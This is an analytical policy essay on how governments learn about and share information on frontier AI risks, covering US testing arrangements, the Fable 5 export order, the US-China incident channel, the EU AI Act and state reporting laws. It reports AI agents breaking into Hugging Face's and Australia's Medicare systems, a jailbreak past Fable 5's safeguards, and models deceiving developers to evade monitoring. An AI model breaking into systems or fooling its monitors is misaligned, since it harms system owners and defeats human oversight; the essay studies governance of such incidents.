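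This last objection is even stronger when a foreign government raises it. If Washington told Beijing that a new American model was safe, Beijing would have to rely on a secret test by an agency whose work includes spying on China. Such a test can inform American policy but would do little to reassure a rival.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over it with companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials planned to give the details only to participants, which left American allies guessing along with everyone else.

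Accounts differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Semafor reported on the day of the meeting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later reported that the White House had shared a draft and that industry had sent back changes. At the August meeting, officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text, so the companies have had to work largely from memory. According to the same report, the text included no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. Only weeks earlier, an AI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

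The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The public record shows that the framework exists and that the large companies have seen it, but not how many models, if any, the NSA has designated.

Some form of review was nevertheless under way before the framework was finished. De Mooy describes a two-week period in which OpenAI limited access to its GPT-5.6 model, and says that roughly 100 organisations had approved access under unpublished criteria. She suspects that companies complied because they thought resisting would be worse for them.

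Days after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit. Publishing evaluations is the simplest form of international transparency, because any foreign government can read them without asking. If the reports are right, the American government took on more testing in the same month that it began telling other countries less about it.

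### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement with the White House, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and stronger internal controls, and interprets it as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

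The accord covers a company's oversight of its own systems, which CAISI's tests do not. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the signatories and the administration set dates at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It would also announce a process for keeping its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum standards for its internal controls and would aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

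If companies keep to this timetable, they should notice more control incidents sooner, which would shorten the detection lag. The effect on the reporting lag is less clear. An auditor who finds a serious failure will tell the company's board, but none of the dated commitments requires the auditor or the board to tell the government, so a developer could honour all of them and still know far more than its home government.

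### Claude Fable 5

Only one case so far has seriously tested voluntary access. On 9 June 2026, a week after the executive order and almost two months before the framework was due, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

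On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order relied on export control law, which restricts the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

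Government testers had seen Fable 5's safeguards before the release. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards in the weeks before launch. It said none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic did not say how many of those hours were the government's, or which agency took part. It later wrote that CAISI had tested both the original safeguards and their replacements, but gave no dates. CAISI probably took part before the launch, given its agreement with the company, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. The government has not published its own account of what it knew.

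Researchers at Amazon, which works with Anthropic on defensive cybersecurity, found the weakness that led to the order. They were able to prompt Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that officials then became aware of the researchers' report, but neither of the company's statements names who gave it to them. The government's own testers apparently had not found the weakness, and there is no sign that Anthropic had reported it.

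How serious it was remains in dispute. Anthropic said that the work involved was routine and defensive, that several weaker models could do the same, and that the technique unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. It also said that when it received the order, the government had given it only verbal evidence and a letter without specifics. The Center for AI Safety's case for the government's caution is that Anthropic had itself judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so an easy way around them would have been a real threat to national security.

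The two sides then spent over two weeks on the problem. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

### Did voluntary access work?

Voluntary access worked well in one respect. Government testers already knew the model, so they could examine Anthropic's remedy within days, sooner than an agency new to the company could have. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

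A law also probably would not have caught the weakness earlier. Mandatory tests before release would have used much the same people and methods, and those people had missed it. A duty on each developer to report problems with its own models would not have covered a discovery by another company. A recognised place to send such a discovery, with staff able to judge how serious it was, would have helped. A government could set one up with or without a reporting duty.

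The case counts against voluntary access in other ways. The tests gave the government information but did not settle how to act on it. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office that issued the order, are both part of the Commerce Department, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Either the officials who wrote the letter had not heard what the testers had found, or they had heard and were not reassured. If they had not heard, then a finding failed to reach another office in the same department, which makes it doubtful that it would reach a foreign ministry.

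No agreed standard existed for how bad a jailbreak must be before anyone acts. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on how much capability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Anthropic hopes this work might eventually serve as a template for international coordination. Two governments with an incident channel would need a shared scale of this kind, because otherwise one might raise an alarm over a flaw that the other considered trivial.

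The episode most weakens the argument that voluntary access encourages candour. Officials who supposedly had no power to punish a developer took its two best models off the market within three days of their release. When they relented, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president had signed an order disclaiming any requirement for approval. A developer that finds a small flaw in its own safeguards now has to consider what happened to Anthropic before it tells anyone.

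Politics adds to the risk. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and the company has sued to overturn the label. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, feared the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. A published law with a right of appeal would give a company more protection against this than informal cooperation, which offers very little.

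Anthropic afterwards promised to share more with the government. It would give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It would also notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat intelligence before publication, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. But it published these commitments on the day the government lifted the controls, after more than two weeks of talks about getting its product back, so they may owe as much to pressure as to goodwill. The commitments set no deadline for notification and do not mention control incidents or the company's internal use of its models.

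Anthropic prefers a statute to voluntary access alone. On the day of the order, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. On 30 June it asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. Its preference deserves some weight because it is one of the two companies with the longest experience of American testing agreements, although a company that already does the work also gains when the law requires its competitors to do it.

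Foreign governments fared badly. The order applied to their citizens, and the only detailed public explanation came from the company, which said it did not know the government's specific concerns. UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before the launch. Read literally, an order covering every foreign national would have barred its British staff from using the model when a second opinion would have been most useful.

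## The case that the main obstacle lies elsewhere

Britain's difficulty in June did not come from a lack of knowledge in Washington about Fable 5. Anthropic says government testers had already examined the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries still lost access without warning.

If a government can know a lot about its AI developers and still not inform its allies, a lack of knowledge may not be the main limit on international transparency. There are two arguments for this view. One is that rival governments would tell each other little even if they knew everything about their developers. The other is that a foreign government can get the information without going through the home government.

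### Geneva, 2024

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping authorised talks on the dangers of AI, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they were less convinced than the Americans that companies were close to artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, so losing control of one seemed remote to them.

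Neither suspicion nor lack of interest has much to do with what a government knows about its own companies. Biden's executive order, which required developers to report large training runs, was in force when the delegations met, and it made no apparent difference. By 2026, Trump had revoked the order, yet Beijing was willing to discuss an incident channel. The Los Angeles Times attributes the change to shared alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. This suggests that a government can become more willing to talk even as it loses legal power over its developers.

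The named accounts of Geneva all come from Americans, and they disagree about Chinese motives. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part, doubts that China was as uninterested in general intelligence as its officials claimed. He notes that leaders of top Chinese developers have complained that they lack the computing power to compete at the frontier. If he is right, the Chinese delegation may have understood the risks but seen no advantage in saying so to a competitor.

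The two governments did reach one agreement that year, in Peru in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. This shows that rivals can agree on something, but the promise concerns only what governments themselves do, like the test ban that Chayes and Chayes used as an example, and neither side needed information from a company. The agreement is therefore also consistent with the opposite view, that deals about AI become difficult when they depend on information held by private companies.

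### How much could the relationship bear?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September 2026 summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, VOA reports. The United States is ahead in AI, he said, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talk of cooperation. Neither government wants to give away its position, since that could reveal how far the one behind has got or how the leader stays ahead.

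Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the American lead is partly helpful, because Trump's confidence in it gives him more room to approve talks. But Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. McGuire believes dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

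Whether rivalry is the main obstacle affects which remedy would help more, as some invented figures show. Suppose developers notice 80 per cent of their serious incidents and report half of those, and the home government passes on one report in ten. The foreign government then hears of 4 per cent of the incidents (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1). A reporting law that developers obeyed perfectly would raise this to 8 per cent. Persuading the home government to pass on half of the reports it already receives would raise it to 20 per cent without a new law. But if the home government already passed on nine reports in ten, the foreign government would hear of 36 per cent, and the reporting law would raise this to 72 per cent.

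No one outside the two governments can measure the last fraction, and it would vary by subject. A government has a strong interest in telling a rival that an agent loose in the rival's power grid is not a deliberate attack, but almost no interest in describing its own companies' unreleased models. McGuire's pessimism is therefore more convincing about capabilities and internal deployment than about control incidents that have already crossed a border.

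### How a finding becomes a secret

Learning more at home may even make information harder to share. Under a 2009 executive order, American officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, so they cannot classify a company's own test results simply because they are alarming. If a developer discovers that its model can disable a common type of industrial controller, it can tell customers, foreign regulators or the press. If the NSA discovers the same thing with its classified benchmarks, officials can classify the result, and any of the company's engineers who are cleared to hear it cannot repeat it.

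An official who wants to tell another government must then get permission, usually after someone has removed whatever would reveal how the agency found out. This lengthens the notification lag and affects some recipients more than others. Britain and the United States have shared signals intelligence since the 1940s, so British officials might learn more from an NSA test than they would have from a civilian one. China would probably learn nothing, and neither would most of the countries where people use American models.

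Classification does not prevent a government from giving an urgent warning, even to an adversary. Since 2015, a directive has required American intelligence agencies to warn the intended victims when they learn of an impending threat to kill, kidnap or seriously injure people. In March 2024 the United States told Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, without revealing its sources. Vladimir Putin publicly dismissed Western warnings as something like blackmail. Three days later, gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall outside the city.

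The Moscow warning weakens the argument about classification and strengthens the one about rivalry. American agencies had the information and found a way to share it, but Russia's leader did not trust them. The practical lesson for AI is to have a civilian agency collect the basic facts of an incident in a form that officials can release, and to leave secret analysis out of the notice. The classification argument is strongest where governments have relied on intelligence agencies instead, as Washington did when it put the NSA in charge of deciding which models to review.

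### What the US-China channel has produced

The channel is the best available test of how much rivals will share, but that test has barely begun. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that by the end of the summit on 25 September 2026, the two governments had agreed on the incident channel and a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

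In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct line for prompt warnings. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) quotes him as saying that the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these subjects.

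Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to the state-run newspaper Global Times (2026), Xi called for better communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The newspaper's account does not mention the incident channel. Even so, Xi's position was far from the one Chinese officials had taken in Geneva, where they treated the loss of control as an academic question. China's summary of the meeting also omitted American chip restrictions, although Washington had tightened them three days earlier and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

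The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, but that its scope and how it would work remained unclear. This is weaker than the September promise to establish a channel. Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Like the nuclear agreement in Peru, this one concerns the governments' own conduct and needs no information from a developer.

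Neither government has published what would trigger a notice. Chan told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that got into a foreign government's files but damaged nothing would not meet that standard, though it would meet the one Triolo thought likely, unauthorised access. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and would have any incident involving nuclear command systems reported quickly to both leaders. Bessent told CNBC in September that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, and named runaway agents and non-state actors, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

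The public does not know who would answer the messages either. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, lead the dialogue, and preparations for it have gone through their trade talks. Neither man runs a body that tests models or investigates intrusions. Both have direct access to their presidents, which is an advantage, but disputes over tariffs and chips could easily affect the AI talks under this arrangement. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods if the two sides can protect sensitive information.

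The published terms do not oblige any company to tell its government anything. In the same September interview, Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the attack on Hugging Face and said that developers could slow down whenever they chose. Holding a company responsible after an attack does not require it to notify the Treasury on the day it happens. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that the dialogue should now turn to what developers must do before they release a system. It appeared on 24 November, before the next round.

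The round was scheduled for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report that appears to be the only public source for the date. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the meeting took place or what came of it. Officials may have met quietly, postponed the meeting, or counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

In the same month, the two countries' armed forces held talks and announced them. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on unsafe encounters between the two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The rivalry is the same in both fields. But navies don't rely on companies to tell them where their own ships are, and the maritime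 talks rest on an agreement from 1998, so officials have had decades to work out what to discuss. The comparison suggests that rivalry alone does not explain the slow start on AI, but it does not show how much is due to private ownership of the information and how much to the newness of the subject.

The record so far gives McGuire's view some support but does not confirm it. Showing that rivals withhold what they know would require an incident that the home government knew about and chose not to pass on. No example from this channel is public, and the channel has no published rule about what to pass on.

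### Going around the home government

Foreign governments do not always have to wait for a notice, since they can test released models themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its cyber abilities a week later. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to cross. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest American models.

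The assessment had limitations. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, and they based Kimi K3's overall cyber score on a single set of 41 tasks. Even so, the British and American governments learned a good deal about a Chinese developer within a week, without the Chinese government having to report anything. If officials did tell CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, they evidently allowed this one. The method misses the same things as any other test of a finished model.

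Developers can also inform foreign governments directly. Anthropic already works with UK AISI, and a developer whose agent has broken into a foreign government's system could contact that government the same day. In a case like OpenAI's intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics service, the victim needs technical facts that only the developer has, such as what the agent was trying to do and what it copied. Sending these facts through Washington first would add delay and perhaps errors.

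But a company chooses which governments to tell and how much to tell them. It has more commercial reason to stay on good terms with countries where it sells its products. An American developer that warned Beijing about a flaw in an unreleased model could be accused of helping an adversary, and the warning might contain technology that it needs an export licence to share. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. The home government can therefore still block the most sensitive disclosures, even when the company contacts the foreign government directly.

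A warning sent directly by a developer also comes without any assurance from the developer's own government. If Chinese officials found an American AI agent in a power company's network, a message from OpenAI would help them remove it but would not show whether an American agency was behind the intrusion. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A government, unlike a developer, can at least speak for its own agencies, although the other side may not believe it.

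### The European Union's power to demand answers

The European Union can bind foreign developers by law instead of relying on their goodwill. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. These companies' duties took effect in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them.

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the records a developer must keep under the Act, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may be given access to source code. A company that refuses, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover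 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply, sets deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counting from when it learns that its model was involved. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories, though the Act still binds these companies if they sell in Europe.

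An American developer could therefore have to send the EU a report that no federal law requires it to send to the US government. In that case, the EU would have the information before the US government did.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the Commission has used its powers since August. The Act does not require it to announce a request for information, and its AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. A developer that expects a formal demand has a reason to answer an informal question, so the power could be effective even if the public sees no sign of its use.

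The Act has gaps where international transparency most needs improvement. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and it contains little about models that a company uses only internally. The Medicare intrusion happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise. If the same had happened to a French ministry, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report the incident to the Commission until it released the model. The Act's definition of a serious incident also depends mostly on actual harm, so it leaves out near misses.

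The Commission must keep what it learns confidential and may share it with regulators outside the EU only where an agreement guarantees adequate protection. Japan and Brazil therefore do not automatically benefit from what it learns, and China is even less likely to. The EU's power over a foreign developer is also limited by how much the developer wants to sell there. A company that finds the demands too heavy can delay or withhold a product in Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

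### Outside evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists who would work within a company and see its systems as they are developed. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see much of what official testers miss, including incidents that staff are still arguing about. They might also shorten the detection lag, because their job would be to look for problems.

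Whether foreign governments gain anything depends on what the evaluators are allowed to say and to whom. The nuclear inspectors whom Barnett took as a model work for a regulator with legal powers and report to it, whereas an embedded evaluator works under terms the company has accepted. If the contract lets the company approve what the evaluator publishes, outsiders will learn little beyond what the company would have told them anyway. If evaluators can publish freely, every government will learn the findings at once, but the company will be careful about what it lets the evaluators see.

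A company can also end the arrangement, and an evaluator that hopes to return next year may be reluctant to embarrass the company. The pledges come from two American developers, so they give Washington no comparable information about DeepSeek or Moonshot. Beijing may doubt that evaluators chosen by American companies are independent. A British evaluator could also lose access if Washington repeated its June order.

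A written right to notify an affected government of a serious control incident within a fixed number of days, without the developer's permission, would remove some of these weaknesses. The developer would probably insist on limiting the notice to basic facts, but those would be enough for the affected government to act, even if the home government knew nothing.

### What would decide between the three views

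All these routes have narrow uses, and the home government can block some of them. They make its knowledge less important for released models and for incidents with a foreign victim, and leave it important for internal deployment and near misses. How important depends on four questions on which the three views differ:

1. Do legal duties yield more than voluntary access? Supporters of reporting laws expect companies to disclose damaging facts under a deadline that they would otherwise keep back. If the reports that reach officials contain only what companies had already volunteered or published, the case for putting the law first is much weaker.
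2. Can early access replace legal power? A government body that sees models before release might learn enough to warn others without being able to compel anyone. The test is whether it also hears about incidents and internal use, or only about the models that developers choose to submit.
3. Does a state with strong powers know more? If it does, domestic law is worth its cost. If a government can demand almost anything from its companies and still lacks the specialists to recognise a dangerous capability, its legal power does little to close the knowledge gap.
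4. Where do the delays arise? Long detection lags would call for better monitoring inside companies, which neither a law on reporting nor a diplomatic channel provides by itself. Long reporting lags would favour a legal deadline. If home governments usually learned within days and foreign governments waited for months, McGuire would be right about where the obstacle lies.

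## What American reporting laws collect and which government receives it

State laws require frontier AI developers to report on their models, but these reports go to state offices, and almost none reach the federal government. The broadest federal requests for information are voluntary. On the evidence so far, the federal government learns more from what developers agree to share than from what the law requires them to report, although it briefly had a reporting rule of its own.

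### The federal rule that lasted less than fifteen months

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies that trained models above the order's computing thresholds had to tell the Commerce Department their training plans, their red-team results and how they protected the model weights from theft. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to disclose its location and total computing power.

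In September 2024 BIS, the Commerce office that later issued the Fable 5 order, proposed making these reports quarterly. A company would have had to tell BIS about any covered training run it was conducting or planned to start within six months, and then answer the office's questions within 30 days. BIS had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. No US state requires this kind of advance notice of training runs.

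The rule would have been less useful for incidents because it set no deadline for reporting them. BIS might have learned of a control incident only months later, in a company's quarterly answers. The Defense Production Act also forbids officials to disclose confidential information collected under it unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. Without that finding, an American diplomat could not have passed a company's answers to the British government or the Chinese government.

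The laws of California, New York and Illinois still use the order's main threshold of 10^26 operations, while Trump's order of June 2026 sets no computing threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in mid-2026, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

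### What California, New York and Illinois require

Of the three laws, only California's had incident reporting in force in 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

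A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. Foreign governments can read these documents, but the developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger national security. The developer also sends the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, confidential summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. These are due every three months unless the developer tells the office it will follow another reasonable schedule.

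All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
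3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police instead of the emergency office. For most incidents, a report is due only after someone has been hurt. Only the deception clause covers events without a victim, and the developer judges whether such an event has materially increased catastrophic risk.

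In California, a large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can pursue. The EU's maximum fine is far higher. A company with billions of dollars in revenue might worry more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit than about California's penalty.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares it clause by clause with California's SB 53 and finds the provisions on internal use nearly identical. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. The New York reports go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also register with the department and renew every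 two years. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in 2026 with support from OpenAI. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, it uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, and developers must report incidents to both Illinois's emergency management agency and its attorney general. They have 72 hours to report after learning enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This should prevent a company from delaying the deadline until it finishes an investigation. California's law leaves more room for such a delay because it refers to "discovering" an incident. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* notes that incident reporting does not begin until 1 January 2028. From that date, large developers will also need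 annual independent audits and must give the audit reports to the same two offices.

The three laws can also apply to foreign companies. Mondaq interprets them as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use, which would include a Chinese developer that crossed the computing threshold. In theory, a state emergency office could then hold a report about a Chinese model that no federal agency had seen.

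### From a state office to a diplomat

SB 53 allows, but does not require, California's attorney general or emergency office to send incident reports to the federal government. It names no federal agency to receive them and sets no deadline. Before sending a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. These same matters would make an incident interesting to another government, so state officials may hesitate longest to share the most important reports.

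The quarterly summaries of internal use are even harder to pass on. The clause on transfers mentions incident reports and reports from employees but not the summaries, and the law requires the emergency office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A state lawyer might still find a way to share a summary with the federal government, but the law does not expressly permit it.

Even an official who wanted to help might not see from a report that an incident had a foreign connection. The law requires the reporting form to ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use, but not where the victims are. If an AI agent built by an American developer had entered a hospital network in Toronto, the emergency office would learn the location only if the developer included it in the description. The office would also have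 to think of telling someone who deals with Canada.

Suppose a developer takes its full 15 days to report an incident, the emergency office spends a week deciding whether to share the report, and a federal agency takes three more days to pass it to the State Department. Diplomats would then learn of the incident 25 days after the developer discovered it, without anyone missing a deadline.

Diplomats could not get the report through a public-records request either, because incident reports are exempt from such requests (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027 the emergency office will send the legislature and the governor an annual summary, anonymised and aggregated, of the incidents it has reviewed. A foreign government might learn from this summary that three incidents had occurred in the past year without learning which companies were involved or whether its own systems were affected.

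California cannot easily take over the diplomacy. The US Constitution forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress. States sign non-binding memoranda, and California has several with Chinese authorities on climate change, so its officials could perhaps warn a foreign government informally. But SB 53 does not list foreign governments among those to whom state officials may send reports.

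A company's own employees have the most direct legal route to the federal government. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the law, and they don't have to go through the emergency office first. Such reports could matter a great deal in an exceptional case, but a government can't rely on whistleblowers for routine information.

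Federal action could also stop states from collecting some of the information they now receive. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If an access agreement with CAISI counts as such a contract and forbids a company from revealing certain findings, the company may not have to report them to California. The terms of these agreements are unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they prevent any reporting.

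### The models that never leave the company

State rules on internal deployment come closest to covering what federal testing misses. CAISI tests the models that developers bring to it, whereas California law requires large developers to assess the risks of models they use internally, including the risk that a model might get around oversight. But Kwon and Casper think regulators still cannot independently find out what internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them.

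They describe the problem as circular. A regulator normally first establishes that the law covers a company's activity, then demands information, checks whether the company is complying and enforces the rules. But to establish that the law covers a model, the regulator may need to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and whether the company is using it. The regulator can compel the company to disclose those facts only after establishing that the law applies.

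Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would require developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request. That is far more than any American agency can demand now, but officials would have to know which companies to ask. The bill bans developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as letting the model out of the developer's custody, so the ban would not help officials find companies that use their models only internally. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of its duty to participate, and nobody would discover it without a whistleblower or an eventual release.

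New York's registration requirement partly breaks the circle, because it obliges developers to identify themselves. California has no equivalent register.

The circle is less of a problem for the companies that matter most now. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are widely known to train models above the threshold, so officials don't need a register to find them. It could be more serious for a secretive newcomer, or for a company that had grown by using its models internally without selling them. With the well-known companies, the difficulty is learning about particular models, because an official with a legal right to ask about a model must first know that it exists.

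Officials are supposed to learn about such models from the periodic summaries, without having to request the information. But neither California nor New York defines the "extensive" internal use that a developer's framework must address. Both laws require summaries of risk assessments but not the test data behind them, and neither gives officials an independent way to check what a company writes.

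Companies also change their models faster than they update the summaries. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then modifies it every day through February by training it further on its own code and giving it new tools. By March the system's abilities may be quite different, even though the company treated each change as too small to report. A government that used the January summary to reassure another country could be wrong without knowing it.

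Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to specify what a useful summary would contain. SB 53 does not specify this, so two companies could both comply and still send reports that officials could not compare. The paper proposes that developers answer questions about capabilities, use, safety measures and governance. For example, they would give the share of their internal computing that goes to models used internally, how long those models usually work without human direction (seconds, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also disclose whether they had tested a model's ability to consistently fool its monitors.

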